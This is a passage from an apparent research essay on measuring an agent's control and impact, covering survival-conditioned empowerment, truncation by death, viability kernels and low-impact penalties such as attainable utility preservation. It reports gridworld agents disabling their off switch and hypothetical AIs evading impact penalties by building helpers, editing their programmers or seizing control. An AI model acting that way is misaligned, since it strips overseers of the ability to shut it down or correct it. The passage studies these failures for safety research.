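The policy that attains the maximum in an empowerment formula is, according to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a device for scoring a state. It does not predict behaviour, so the objection that no sensible robot would pull a lethal lever 999,997 times in a million does not apply. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also note that a capacity, strictly, describes sending messages over many repeated uses. Read this way, the conditioned score is the number of bits per surviving run, and failed runs do not lower it.

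Fixing the mix of actions in advance removes the jump. If the robot tries all four levers equally often, the fourth lever's share of the survivors is s / (3 + s), where s is now the chance of surviving that lever. The score is 2 bits when the lever is safe, 1.95 when it is fatal half the time and about 1.58 when the robot survives it one time in a million. However, the score now depends on an arbitrary choice of mix, which channel capacity was supposed to remove. Ignoring any action with less than, say, a 1 per cent chance of survival keeps the maximisation over mixes but only moves the jump to 1 per cent.

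The definition also has to specify when the agent must be alive. Suppose pulling the fourth lever always lights the fourth lamp and burns out the robot's power supply a second later. A camera on the wall then photographs the lamps, and its pictures would show that the robot can light any of the four. If the robot has to be running when the camera takes its picture, the conditioned score is 1.58 bits, because pulling the fourth lever has already shut it down. If it only has to be running when it pulls the lever, the score is 2 bits. The second rule is better for a supervisor worried about a robot that could use its last charge to lock the doors.

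### Survivors who are not comparable

People often want a measure of control to compare designs, but comparing only survivors creates a problem that a single score does not have. *Causal Inference* (Ding and Li, 2017) defines a causal effect as a comparison of what would happen to the same units under different treatments. Random assignment makes the two groups in a trial alike at the start, but it does not keep the survivors alike if the treatment affects who survives. Statisticians call this problem truncation by death.

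*Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* describes an imaginary trial in which some people with severe arthritis have knee surgery and others do not. The surgery raises the risk of dying, and the outcome is knee pain after a year. If surgery mainly kills frail patients, and frail patients tend to have more pain, the surgical group's survivors will report less pain even if the operation did not improve anyone's knee.

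In *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death*, Wang, Zhou and Richardson (2016) sort patients into four types by whether they would survive with and without the treatment. Always-survivors live either way, and the doomed die either way. Protected patients live only with the treatment, and harmed patients live only without it. Treated survivors are therefore a mix of always-survivors and protected patients, while untreated survivors are a mix of always-survivors and harmed patients, so comparing the two groups means comparing different mixes of patients.

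The error can go in either direction. *Long-term memory effects of an incremental blood pressure intervention* considers a treatment that lengthens lives and may also protect memory. It explains that the treated survivors may include less healthy people who would otherwise have died, and their presence can hide a real benefit. Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026), in *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework*, show that treated and untreated survivors can also differ when the treatment has no effect on the outcome of any always-survivor.

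Suppose an engineer tests a bold robot controller and a cautious one. Half the test environments are calm and half are rough, and each run produces a score for control.

| Environment | Bold controller | Cautious controller |
|---|---|---|
| Calm (half of environments) | 7 | 8 |
| Rough (half of environments) | Robot destroyed | 2 |

The bold controller's surviving robots average 7, while the cautious controller's robots all survive and average 5. Comparing only survivors favours the bold controller because it excludes its robots that failed. The cautious controller does better in calm environments, and only its robots survive in rough ones.

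The survivor average causal effect, usually shortened to SACE, avoids this by using only the cases that would survive under either treatment:

SACE = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S(1) = S(0) = 1].

Y(1) and S(1) are the outcome and survival with the treatment, and Y(0) and S(0) are the same without it. Wang and colleagues trace the idea to work by Robins in 1986. In the example, only the calm environments qualify. The bold controller scores 7 there and the cautious one scores 8, so the cautious controller does better by 1 point.

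Recording zero for a destroyed robot gives a third answer. The bold controller then averages 3.5 and the cautious one 5, so the cautious one leads by 1.5 points. This answer depends on where zero lies on the scale. If the engineer subtracts 5 from every living score but still records zero for destruction, the bold controller leads by 1 point. The other two comparisons do not change. If the scores are bits of empowerment, the engineer cannot shift them this way, because zero bits has a fixed meaning. Choosing a value for death is a bigger problem with quality-of-life scores because, according to *Statistical methods and graphical displays of quality of life with survival outcomes*, few questionnaires specify one.

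Comparing survivors is harmless when the choice under study does not affect who survives. In the original lever machine, for example, the runs that survive one lever would have survived any other. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* discusses the SCORAD trial, whose treatments were not meant to prolong life and produced no statistically significant difference in survival. If one of them had kept frail patients alive, comparing survivors would have given a biased estimate for the always-survivors. Conditioning on survival can also make an agent appear to control things it has no influence over.

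### Finding the always-survivors

Nobody can directly observe which patients are always-survivors, because each patient receives only one of the treatments. Researchers often assume monotonicity, which means that the treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Zehavi and Nevo explain that, in a randomised trial, this assumption is enough to calculate the share of patients who are always-survivors, but not the treatment's effect on them.

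In the example of the two controllers, robots with the cautious controller survive everywhere, so monotonicity holds if caution counts as the treatment. Every robot that survives with the bold controller is then an always-survivor, and these robots average 7. Half of the robots with the cautious controller must also be always-survivors, but an engineer who did not record the terrain cannot tell which half. If they are the ones that scored 8, the cautious controller is better by 1. If they are the ones that scored 2, the bold controller is better by 5. The data are compatible with either result and with anything in between.

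Analysts who want a single number need further assumptions. For their main result, Zehavi and Nevo assume that among patients who survive with the treatment and share the same recorded characteristics, the outcome is unrelated to whether they would have died without the treatment. The controller example violates this assumption if the terrain goes unrecorded, because a score of 2 occurs only in environments that would have destroyed the bold robot. The assumption becomes reasonable once the engineer records the terrain. No trial of the original treatment can check it directly, since that would require observing the same patient both with and without the treatment.

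AI developers have an advantage over doctors because they can test two controllers in identical copies of a simulated environment. If the terrain alone decides which robots survive, this identifies the always-survivors exactly. The test is less conclusive when chance also affects the run. Suppose two actions each destroy the robot with probability one half. The always-survivors could be half of all runs, if the same random events are fatal under both actions, or none, if every event that is fatal under one action is harmless under the other. Both possibilities fit the same transition probabilities, which are all that ordinary empowerment requires. Running the simulator twice with the same random numbers would give an answer, but that answer would depend on how the programmer had used those numbers.

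The always-survivors can also be too few to be of interest. In a trial, they only have to survive under two treatments. A similar version of empowerment would count only the runs in which the agent would survive every action open to it. If ten actions each carry an independent 10 per cent risk of destruction, 35 per cent of runs qualify. With fifty actions, about half of one per cent do. If the robot can switch itself off, no run qualifies. The same is true if the lethal fourth lever is always fatal. If the agent would survive that lever one time in a million, the score would be based on a millionth of all runs.

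Zhao and colleagues add an ethical objection from medicine. Always-survivors are often healthier than other patients, and a doctor does not know whether the next patient is one of them. A recommendation based on always-survivors could expose everyone else to a treatment that is useless or harmful for them.

One could instead ask what the outcome would have been if the patient had not died. Ortholand, Lee and Bind (2026), in *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death*, point out that this requires imagining an intervention that prevents death and leaves everything else unchanged. They consider such an intervention highly implausible for most chronic diseases, where the same process disables and kills patients. It is easier to imagine one for the lever machine, because a backup battery would keep the robot running without affecting the levers. The result would again be 2 bits. For the bold robot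 in rough terrain, the answer depends on whether the engineer imagines a tougher shell, a softer landing or a different route.

### Reporting survival alongside control

Even a correctly estimated SACE does not measure how many patients a treatment kills. Ortholand and colleagues simulated trials of a treatment that improved patients' functioning but shortened their lives. The SACE alone showed only the benefit, as did the median of a combined score that ranked death as the worst outcome. Another combined measure, the probability that a patient fares better with the treatment than without it, started above one half and fell below it as deaths accumulated.

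They recommend reporting the SACE together with the difference in average survival time over the study period. They prefer this to a combined ranking because some people with a fatal illness would choose a shorter life with less disability, and a ranking that places death at the bottom counts that as the worse outcome. The choice of measure affected the results when they analysed a trial of the drug olesoxime in 512 people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease that destroys motor function. At twelve months, both combined measures indicated a benefit, with 95 per cent intervals that excluded no effect, while the intervals for the SACE and for survival time included no effect.

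A report on the two controllers could take the same form: the cautious controller survives twice as often, and it scores 1 point higher where both survive. For a single robot, the two numbers would be its chance of staying on and its control while on. *Longitudinal Data with Follow-up Truncated by Death* (Kurland, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) shows that different methods in medicine correspond to different ways of splitting up the joint distribution of outcomes and survival, and recommends choosing the method that fits the research aim. A supervisor deciding how closely to watch a running robot and an insurer estimating a year's damage have different aims, so they could reasonably use different numbers.

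Zhao and colleagues try to include every patient in the comparison without giving death a score. They divide each patient's time into the period when the patient would be alive under either treatment and any extra time that one treatment adds. The first period can be used to compare the treatments' causal effects for everyone, including people who die early. The second can be used to describe what the extra life is like, which matters if a treatment prolongs life only in a severely compromised state.

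Suppose that in rough terrain a bold controller scores 4 points an hour for two hours before the robot crashes, and a cautious one scores 2 points an hour for ten hours. Over the two hours that the robot would survive under either controller, the bold one scores 8 points and the cautious one scores 4. The cautious controller earns another 16 points in its eight extra hours, so its lifetime total is higher, at 20 points to 8. Lifetime totals alone would not show that the bold controller was ahead during the hours both would survive.

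Zhao and colleagues applied their measures to a trial of two chemotherapy regimens in 487 men with advanced prostate cancer. Patients rated their quality of life from 0 to 100. Each estimate below is the difference between the regimens in how much those ratings changed from the start of the trial.

| Comparison | Estimated advantage of the newer regimen |
|---|---|
| Always-survivors at one year | 5.99 points |
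| Last rating within the period that both regimens would allow | 4.28 points |
| Average rating within that period | 1.47 points |
| Last rating before death or the end of the study, whenever that came | 0.91 points |

All four confidence intervals include zero, so the trial does not establish that either regimen gave patients a better quality of life. The spread of the estimates still shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The estimated share of always-survivors also shrank over the year, so the SACEs at three and twelve months apply to different groups of men. The newer regimen added about 0.6 months of life within the first year. The estimated quality of life in that extra time was lower than at the start, though its confidence interval also includes an improvement.

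These measures still depend on how long each patient would have lived under the treatment they did not receive. Another proposal in the same paper avoids this dependence by supposing that a treatment has two components, one that affects survival and one that affects quality of life directly. Researchers could then hold the survival component fixed and vary the other, and a future trial with four groups could in principle test each combination. Nobody can currently split a chemotherapy drug this way, but engineers could combine the cautious controller's navigation software with the bold controller's arm software. The method would fail if the bold arm movements tipped the robot over, because the second component would then affect survival too.

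### Empowerment on states the agent can maintain

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) restricts the measure differently, to states in which the agent could stay alive indefinitely. It simulates an agent that moves left or right around a ring, suffers random damage and has a limited budget for moving and repairing itself. The score is the median empowerment over those states, with the agent's position on the ring as the outcome.

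Tsiokos finds these states by elimination. The procedure starts with every state that counts as safe, for example because the budget has not run out. It then removes each state in which every action the budget allows has some chance of leading outside the set. Removing these states may leave others without a safe action, so the procedure repeats until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states form the viability kernel, the largest set of states in which the agent always has an action that is certain to keep it inside the set.

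With all the standard features on, the kernel contained 64 states and the median empowerment over two steps was 1.661 bits. With more noise, the kernel still had 64 states, but the median fell to 1.153 bits. Without the ability to repair itself, the agent could not maintain any state, so the kernel was empty. Tsiokos assigns an empty kernel a score of 0 by convention, whereas the zero that empowerment gives a dead agent comes from a channel calculation.

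The restriction applies only to the agent's starting states. From each one, the calculation includes every sequence of actions that the starting budget allows, even sequences that lead out of the kernel. The result is therefore an unconditional measure on selected starting states, which includes futures in which the agent fails.

Under this rule, an action with even a one-in-a-million chance of disaster cannot help to keep a state in the kernel, whereas survival-conditioned empowerment gives full credit to an action with a one-in-a-million chance of survival. The lever machine's kernel is empty if there is any chance that the supervisor will cut the power, so the machine scores 0 by Tsiokos's convention, compared with 1 bit over all futures and 2 bits among survivors. If cuts become impossible, its score jumps from 0 to 2 bits. Tsiokos acknowledges that the rule is conservative and that some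 applications may prefer one that weighs risks. Real power supplies always have some chance of failing, so anyone applying the strict rule to a physical robot would have to decide which risks to treat as zero.

Comparing kernels can also bring back the problem of mismatched survivors. In another experiment, Tsiokos varied the rate of damage and the cost of repair and required the agent to be undamaged as well as solvent. The kernel ranged from 0 to 56 states and the median empowerment from 0 to 2.32 bits. When harsher conditions remove states from the kernel, the median describes only the remaining states. If the states with the least control drop out first, the median can rise even though the agent has not gained control in any state.

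## Control measured against a world without the agent

Empowerment and POWER start from an agent's options. Another approach is to ask how different the world is because the agent exists. Suppose the warehouse robot presses a button every evening to turn on the outside lights, but a timer would turn them on a second later anyway. Without the robot, the evening would be almost the same. If influence is the difference an agent's presence makes, the robot has almost no influence over the lights. The natural comparison is then with a world in which nobody started the robot.

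This approach doesn't require a score for being off. If the supervisor cuts the power before the robot has done anything, the warehouse ends up much as it would have without a robot, so that future adds nothing to the difference. If the robot locks the doors first, the difference remains after the shutdown. Calculating empowerment requires listing everything the robot could have done, but a supervisor can estimate the difference without that list.

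### A start signal that can fail

Armstrong and Levinstein make the comparison precise with the start signal described earlier, which an unstable gas may block. They use X to mean that the signal arrives and ¬X to mean that it doesn't, and compare the probabilities of future worlds in the two cases.

P(w | ¬X) is the probability of a world w given a failed start. If the signal could never fail, this would be zero divided by zero. Once failure is possible, the exact probability of failure cancels out. Suppose the gas blocks the signal to the lever machine in 1,000 of every million runs. The lamps stay dark in all 1,000, so the probability of darkness given a failed start is 1. If the gas blocked 100,000 runs instead, the lamps would stay dark in all of them, and the probability would still be 1.

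The reason for the failure matters. If the signal failed only during citywide blackouts, worlds where the AI didn't start would differ from the others in ways unrelated to the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein note that someone interested only in causal consequences might prefer a different kind of supposition, but they use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity. If random noise in a gas determines whether the signal fails, the two approaches should agree, as long as nothing else important depends on that noise.

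Comparing complete descriptions of the world would not work. Every description either includes a running AI or doesn't, so its probability is zero on one side of the comparison. Armstrong and Levinstein instead group together worlds that match on a long list of variables, perhaps billions of them, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They leave out variables that reveal the start directly, such as the AI's own electricity use. One version of their impact score is the largest gap between the two probabilities:

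R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|, over all combinations of values V.

The AI then maximises u − μR, where u scores its task and μ sets the weight of the penalty.

### Half the probability, or all of it

On the lever machine, the relevant variables are the four lamps. If the robot's policy is to pull lever 1, the probabilities are as follows.

| Outcome | Never started | Started, all futures | Started, surviving futures only |
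|---|---|---|---|
| All lamps dark | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Lamp 1 lit | 0 | ½ | 1 |

Starting the robot moves half the probability from darkness to lamp 1, so R is ½. If we count only the runs in which the robot survives, all the probability moves and R is 1. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula gives ½ because it conditions on the robot being started, not on what happens to it afterwards.

The score would be the same for any other lever, and for a machine with no levers that lights lamp 1 whenever it has power. That machine has zero empowerment because it has no choices. If R were the highest score that any policy could achieve, it would measure what the robot could do, but the four-lever machine and the machine without levers would still both score ½. How much difference an agent makes is therefore separate from how much choice it has, and a supervisor may need to know both.

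The largest gap can also understate the AI's effect. Suppose that without the AI the future is equally likely to be any of a million combinations of values, and with the AI it is equally likely to be any of a different million. None of the original futures is still possible, but R is only one millionth because no combination's probability has changed by more than that. In an earlier LessWrong post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong suggested adding up the gaps instead. Half of that sum is the share of probability that has moved, which is 1 in this example and still ½ on the lever machine. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" alternatives to the maximum, and this example is a reason to use one.

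### Three baselines and two faults

Researchers who test impact measures in simulations usually replace the never-started world with something easier to compute. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

- The **starting-state baseline** is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The **inaction baseline** is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing all along.
- The **stepwise inaction baseline** is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

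On the lever machine, all three are the same row of unlit lamps. They differ when the world changes on its own or when the agent has already acted.

Suppose a vase is on a conveyor belt and will break when it falls off the end. Its owner has thrown it out, and a nearby robot has a different job to do. Under the starting-state baseline, the robot receives a penalty when the vase breaks, because the world can no longer return to how it began. The robot can avoid the penalty by lifting the vase off the belt. This fault, in which the agent prevents changes that have nothing to do with it, is called interference.

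Krakovna and colleagues tested whether an agent would interfere with a dish of sushi moving along a conveyor belt towards a hungry diner. With the starting-state baseline, the two penalties that were sensitive to the size of a change made the agent take the sushi off the belt. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent could get back to the starting state, did not, because that state was out of reach whatever the agent did and the penalty was always at its maximum. With either inaction baseline, every penalty led to near-optimal behaviour.

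Now suppose the robot's job is to save the vase. In the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase departs from the baseline at every later step. The robot can lift the vase off the belt, collect its reward and then put the vase back so that it breaks. In this behavior, called offsetting, the agent undoes its own work to return to the baseline. Most of the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues combined with the inaction baseline produced offsetting. The exceptions were mainly penalties that ignored reversible changes, such as lifting a vase, and so gave the agent no penalty to offset.

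| Baseline | Avoids interference | Avoids offsetting |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes |
| Inaction | Yes | No |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes |

The stepwise baseline avoids offsetting because the agent incurs the penalty for saving the vase only once, when it earns the reward. After that, the baseline also contains an intact vase.

Offsetting is a fault in a penalty, but it isn't evidence that the inaction baseline measures influence badly. A record of what the robot changed should include the saved vase for as long as it stays intact. The stepwise baseline omits this change because it measures only the latest action's influence, in a world that the agent's earlier actions have already shaped. It no longer makes the original comparison with a world without the agent.

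Removing every reason for an agent to offset its effects also removes good reasons. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. A stepwise penalty that looks ahead counts the broken vase against the agent when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty. The paper distinguishes changes that are only a means to a task, such as opening the door, from changes that are the task's goal, such as rescuing a vase. Agents should undo the first kind and leave the second alone, but none of the three baselines distinguishes them.

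A compromise is to compare a short plan with doing nothing over the same period. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that this would encourage an agent to close a door it has just opened, but not to reverse things it did long ago. Reversing old changes can do serious harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on them.

### Attainable utility preservation

A baseline supplies the comparison world, but a measure also needs a way to express how far the actual world is from it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use changes in what the agent could achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them:

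Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. POWER averages a similar quantity over many goals. The agent divides the penalty by the total reward it could attain by doing nothing, then maximises its task reward minus λ times the result. A larger λ makes the agent more cautious.

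The auxiliary goals don't have to describe what people care about. Breaking a machine in a factory makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including some chosen at random. Turner and colleagues normally used thirty random goals in their experiments, but found five were enough.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses because otherwise it would not discourage the agent from preventing its own shutdown. Suppose doing nothing leads to shutdown, after which the agent can attain no reward under either of two auxiliary goals. Disabling the off switch would let it attain 10 under the first and 6 under the second. A penalty on losses alone would be zero, because the agent could attain more reward under both goals, but the absolute changes add up to 16.

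One test environment was a gridworld, a small simulated grid, with a goal square and an off switch. Unless the agent disabled the switch within two steps, the episode ended before it could reach the goal. The best behavior was therefore to leave the switch alone and fail the task. Turner and colleagues compared the full method with several variants and with other agents.

| Agent | What it did with the off switch |
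|---|---|
| No penalty | Disabled it |
| Full method: stepwise baseline, absolute change, simulated look-ahead | Left it alone |
| Same, with the inaction baseline | Left it alone |
| Same, with the starting-state baseline | Disabled it |
| Same, but penalising only losses | Disabled it |
| No look-ahead | Disabled it |
| Relative reachability, which penalises only lost access to states | Disabled it |

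Look-ahead matters because an agent that does nothing for one step still has time to disable the switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which earns 1 point per step. In Turner and colleagues' calculation, the penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is only 1, because an agent that did nothing at that step could still disable it at the next. A comparison with actual shutdown would make the penalty 1/(1 − γ), or 250 points at the discount they used. The full method comes closer to that comparison by simulating what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing for several steps.

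The agent without look-ahead and the agent with the starting-state baseline left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. At those values, the agent without look-ahead also never finished its task in any environment, because the penalty for ending the episode outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

Krakovna and colleagues ran their own version of the test and partly disagree. Their agents also disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses relative to the inaction baseline, and left it alone when the penalty counted gains as well as losses. But with the starting-state baseline, their agents left the switch alone under every penalty. The researchers attribute this to the fact that disabling the switch is irreversible. They also report that the difference between counting only losses and counting both did not hold in another gridworld, where an interruption left the agent stuck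 instead of ending the episode.

The results therefore depend on how the model represents shutdown. Attainable utility preservation compares what the agent could achieve, so it needs a value for being off, even though comparing worlds seemed to avoid the need to score an absent agent. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, that value is zero under every auxiliary goal. If being off earned the average reward, as it does in the calculation of POWER, disabling the switch would usually change the totals less and so incur a smaller penalty.

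Because the penalty concerns the agent's own abilities, the agent can also evade it by delegating. Naiff and Goel describe work by Armstrong showing that an agent can build a second agent that it does not control, and that the second can gain power without making the first more able. For example, a lever robot could build a helper that lights all the lamps without increasing the robot's own attainable reward. Armstrong and Levinstein's score would register the lamps whichever machine lit them.

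Krakovna and colleagues object to the seemingly simpler approach of comparing the agent's empowerment with its empowerment in the baseline world, because empowerment depends on how many states the agent can reach, not on which ones. If an agent destroyed the sushi and put a vase in its place, its empowerment might not change, so the comparison would miss the loss.

Researchers have since adapted attainable utility preservation to other settings. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli) scaled it to large worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, using a single random auxiliary goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi) proposed a design for agents that accept correction, which included a version of the method based on the agent's beliefs. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaced attainable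 rewards with scores from a group of overseers and tested the result on language-model agents.

### Absence is not inaction

A self-driving car's trip can look like a modest change compared with a world where nobody started the car and it is still in the garage, but like a dramatic rescue compared with one where the car does nothing on a bend and leaves the road. Krakovna and colleagues describe an odd result of using the second baseline at every step: the car incurs no penalty for spilling coffee on its seats, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't always help. Lindner and colleagues point out that if the AI takes over from a human driver on a highway, doing nothing is dangerous from the first moment.

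People also react to an idle machine, so Armstrong and Levinstein propose keeping the AI in a sealed box where nobody can see whether it is on. The box is meant to ensure that any visible difference between the two worlds comes from the AI's decisions and not from people's reactions to its presence. It is not meant to stop the AI from acting.

They also consider giving the never-started world a stand-in for the AI. If an AI recommends a stock and the alternative is silence, the existence of any recommendation is itself a large difference between the two worlds. If a random selector instead picks one of a thousand stocks whenever the AI fails to start, both worlds contain a recommendation. The selector finds the best stock one time in a thousand, so the AI's contribution is a better chance of a good pick. This is a sensible way to measure the value of the AI's advice, but the result depends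 on the stand-in. The AI's contribution would look smaller if the stand-in were a skilled human analyst.

### Others who would fill the gap

The timer in the warehouse seemed to show that the robot had no influence over the lights. Arbital's wiki page *Low impact* describes a case with the same structure in which that kind of conclusion is much harder to accept. Two AIs share a task, and each would do all of it if the other failed. Each can correctly calculate that the world would be almost the same without it, although together they may have an enormous effect.

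Suppose a second lever robot pulls lever 1 whenever the first one hasn't started, and the supervisor is equally likely to cut its power. Lamp 1 then comes on half the time with or without the first robot, so the first robot scores zero. The second robot also scores zero if the arrangement is symmetrical. Removing both leaves the lamps dark, so the pair scores ½. An agent could also create this situation by building its own backup, which would lower its measured impact.

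Armstrong and Levinstein use a similar effect to get useful work out of low-impact AIs. In their example, two AIs each calculate one of the two coordinates for a laser that could deflect an asteroid. Each considers only the worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds, the laser misses whatever coordinate the AI supplies, so supplying the correct one counts as low impact. When both are on, the laser hits the asteroid. The example is benign, but it shows that agents with low individual scores can still have a large effect together.

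One remedy is to compare the actual world with a world in which nobody started any of the agents involved. This requires a rule for which agents to remove together. If we also remove the warehouse timer, the robot and the timer together have complete influence over the lights. The example that made the never-started world look natural then no longer supports a score of zero for the robot alone.

People can also make up for the agent's absence, for instance by restarting a robot whose start signal failed. If builders predict how a robot will behave before deciding whether to start it, its policy may influence even the world in which it never runs.

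### Chaotic worlds

Starting a robot moves some air, which may change the weather all over the world within months. If a measure compares one complete history with another, every action will therefore eventually have an enormous impact. Lindner and colleagues warn that an agent with a strong penalty would then do nothing at all, while an agent with a weaker one might cause real harm, because its penalty would not distinguish the harm from ordinary chaotic change. Arbital adds that an agent that is going to disturb the weather anyway has no reason not to send a hurricane somewhere useful to it.

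The reply is to compare probabilities instead of histories. *The mathematics of reduced impact* estimates the probability of an outcome with the AI and without it, and only then takes the difference. Suppose one hurricane a year hits one of a hundred equally exposed towns. Starting the AI may well change which town it hits, so the two histories will differ 99 times in 100. But if nobody can predict the change, each town's probability is 1 per cent in both cases, and the difference is zero. If the AI steers the hurricane towards one town, that town's probability rises from 1 per cent to nearly 100, a difference of almost 99 percentage points.

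Armstrong and Levinstein apply the same reasoning to an AI that makes breakfast for an undecided voter. The voter chooses Alice partly because breakfast was apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins by one vote. They argue that this should count as low impact, because many small things could have changed the result of such a close election. Lindner and colleagues considered the probabilistic approach promising, but in 2021 they knew of no one who had implemented it.

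Arbital objects that limiting impact to what someone can foresee confuses the world with a model of it, and might allow an AI to release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. This is less of a problem if the list of variables includes the number of people poisoned, which would rise predictably even if the victims' identities were unknown. But the score still depends on whose probabilities the measure uses. A better forecaster could predict more of an AI's effects, so the same action would receive a higher score.

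Comparing probabilities also defends the measure better than it defends the penalty. A commenter on Armstrong's post predicted that a powerful AI would take over large parts of the world to cancel its own side effects and keep events close to the baseline. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that edits its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. In both cases, the AI would get a low score on the chosen variables by exercising a great deal of control. Someone looking only at the score would miss this unless the variables also covered the means the AI used.

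### How much it helps to know that the AI was on

Armstrong's post suggests another way to put the comparison. If an AI has little impact, learning whether it was on should not help much in predicting the future. If it is about to take over the world, few facts would help more. Armstrong and Levinstein formalise this with a large set of utility functions, each of which assigns a value to every possible future. They look for the largest change that knowledge of X makes to the expected value of any of them:

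R = max |E(u | F, X) − E(u | F, ¬X)|.

The maximum is over utility functions u and sets of other known facts F. The utility functions must not assign value to the start itself. On the lever machine, a function that gives 1 point when lamp 1 is lit has an expected value of ½ if the robot started and 0 if it didn't, so the difference is again ½.

If the same thing is measured in bits, the result depends on the chance of a failed start. If the robot starts half the time and always pulls lever 1, knowing whether it started supplies 0.31 bits of information about the lamps on average. If it starts 999 times in 1,000, its influence is the same, but the figure falls to about 0.001 bits because an onlooker already expects it to have started. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula avoids this by directly comparing what happens when the robot starts with what happens when it doesn't, without weighting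 the two cases by how often they occur.

Armstrong also considers how the AI affects the importance of other facts. If nobody builds a powerful AI this year, the name of the next US president matters more than whether some combination of lights and sounds could hack a human mind. If such an AI exists and wants power, the second fact probably matters more. A large change in which facts matter would therefore be a sign of high impact. Armstrong admits to having no clear way to measure importance.

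The last variant uses evidence from the future. Armstrong and Levinstein compare a low-impact AI to a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace, so that nobody today could tell whether that person existed. They measure how much future data an ideal reasoner would need before the evidence about whether the AI existed favoured one answer by more than ten to one. On the lever machine, a single lit lamp shows that someone started the robot. A dark row is twice as likely if nobody did. If someone either starts the robot every night or never does, an onlooker would need four dark nights to pass the threshold.

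## Control credited to the decision rule, not the running copy

Scoring agents one at a time can miss the influence of a group, as it did with the two robots that would each fill in for the other. A comment on Wolfgang Schwarz's post *On Functional Decision Theory* describes an aircraft with three identical autopilots and a circuit that obeys the majority. The designers want no single autopilot to matter, because a cosmic ray might corrupt one. If one autopilot issues a different command, the other two outvote it, so none of the three has much control over the plane. But all three run the same program, and a different program would fly the plane somewhere else, so the obvious choice is to credit the control to the program, or more exactly to the policy it carries out.

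Crediting the policy with control also suggests that a comparison with the never-started world should remove all agents that follow the same policy together. And it allows for control over whether any copy runs at all, which no running copy can have.

### A builder who predicts

Suppose a builder receives a program for a robot with two levers, each of which lights its own lamp. Before switching the robot on, the builder predicts which lever the program would pull. The prediction is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever lever the program would pull. The builder starts the robot only if the prediction is lever 1.

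| Policy | Never started | Lamp 1 lit | Lamp 2 lit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull lever 1 | 10% | 90% | 0 |
| Pull lever 2 | 90% | 0 | 10% |

The policy affects the robot's existence through a channel with a 10 per cent error rate, as in the lamp box with faulty wiring, so the capacity is again about 0.53 bits. If the outcome also includes the lamps, the capacity is about 0.77 bits.

A robot that the builder has already started has 1 bit of control over which lamp comes on, because its choice of lever determines the lamp. But nothing it does can change whether the builder started it. If it takes its existence as given, it has zero bits of control over that existence.

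Both calculations use the same formula but intervene at different points. The 0.53 bits come from swapping the program before the builder examines it, and the zero comes from overriding the lever command after the start. Swapping the program changes the chance of a start from 90 per cent to 10 per cent, so the policy's influence is causal. A company that tests programs in simulation and deploys only those that behave well is a builder of this kind. Explaining why the deployed programs behave as they do requires a measure that includes this selection. A survival-conditioned measure gives the robot 1 bit for the lamps but leaves the selection out.

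### Choosing an output for every copy

Decision theory must address whether the robot should consider this control when choosing a lever. Suppose lamp 1 is worth 2 points to the robot, lamp 2 is worth 3, and never starting is worth nothing. A program that pulls lever 1 earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points on average, and one that pulls lever 2 earns 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Once the robot is running, though, pulling lever 2 earns 3 points and pulling lever 1 earns only 2.

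Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about, so it recommends lever 2. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose evaluating the output of the agent's decision function instead. *Cheating Death in Damascus* explains that this relies on subjunctive dependence, which means that if a function's output were different, every system computing that function would give the different output. If the builder predicts by working through the program, imagining a different choice of lever means imagining a different prediction, so functional decision theory recommends lever 1. The closely related updateless decision theory also recommends lever 1. It chooses the policy that looks best before any observation, including the observation that one is running, and then sticks to it.

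These recommendations depend on the builder's accuracy. Below 60 per cent, always pulling lever 2 earns more than always pulling lever 1, even when judged in advance. At 50 per cent, the policy has no control over whether the robot exists.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) shows the difference in a diagram with separate variables for the agent's decision and the rule that produces it. Functional decision theory evaluates interventions on the rule. In the builder example, the rule physically affects the prediction because the builder examines the program. The twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners who reason identically choose in separate rooms whether to betray each other, is harder. Neither prisoner's policy causes the other's, so choosing a policy in advance is not enough to justify cooperating. Functional decision theory treats the twin's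 policy as a logical consequence of one's own, which would require something like a formal theory of logical causality. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that nobody had fully formalised updateless or functional decision theory.

### Sleeping Beauty and linked decisions

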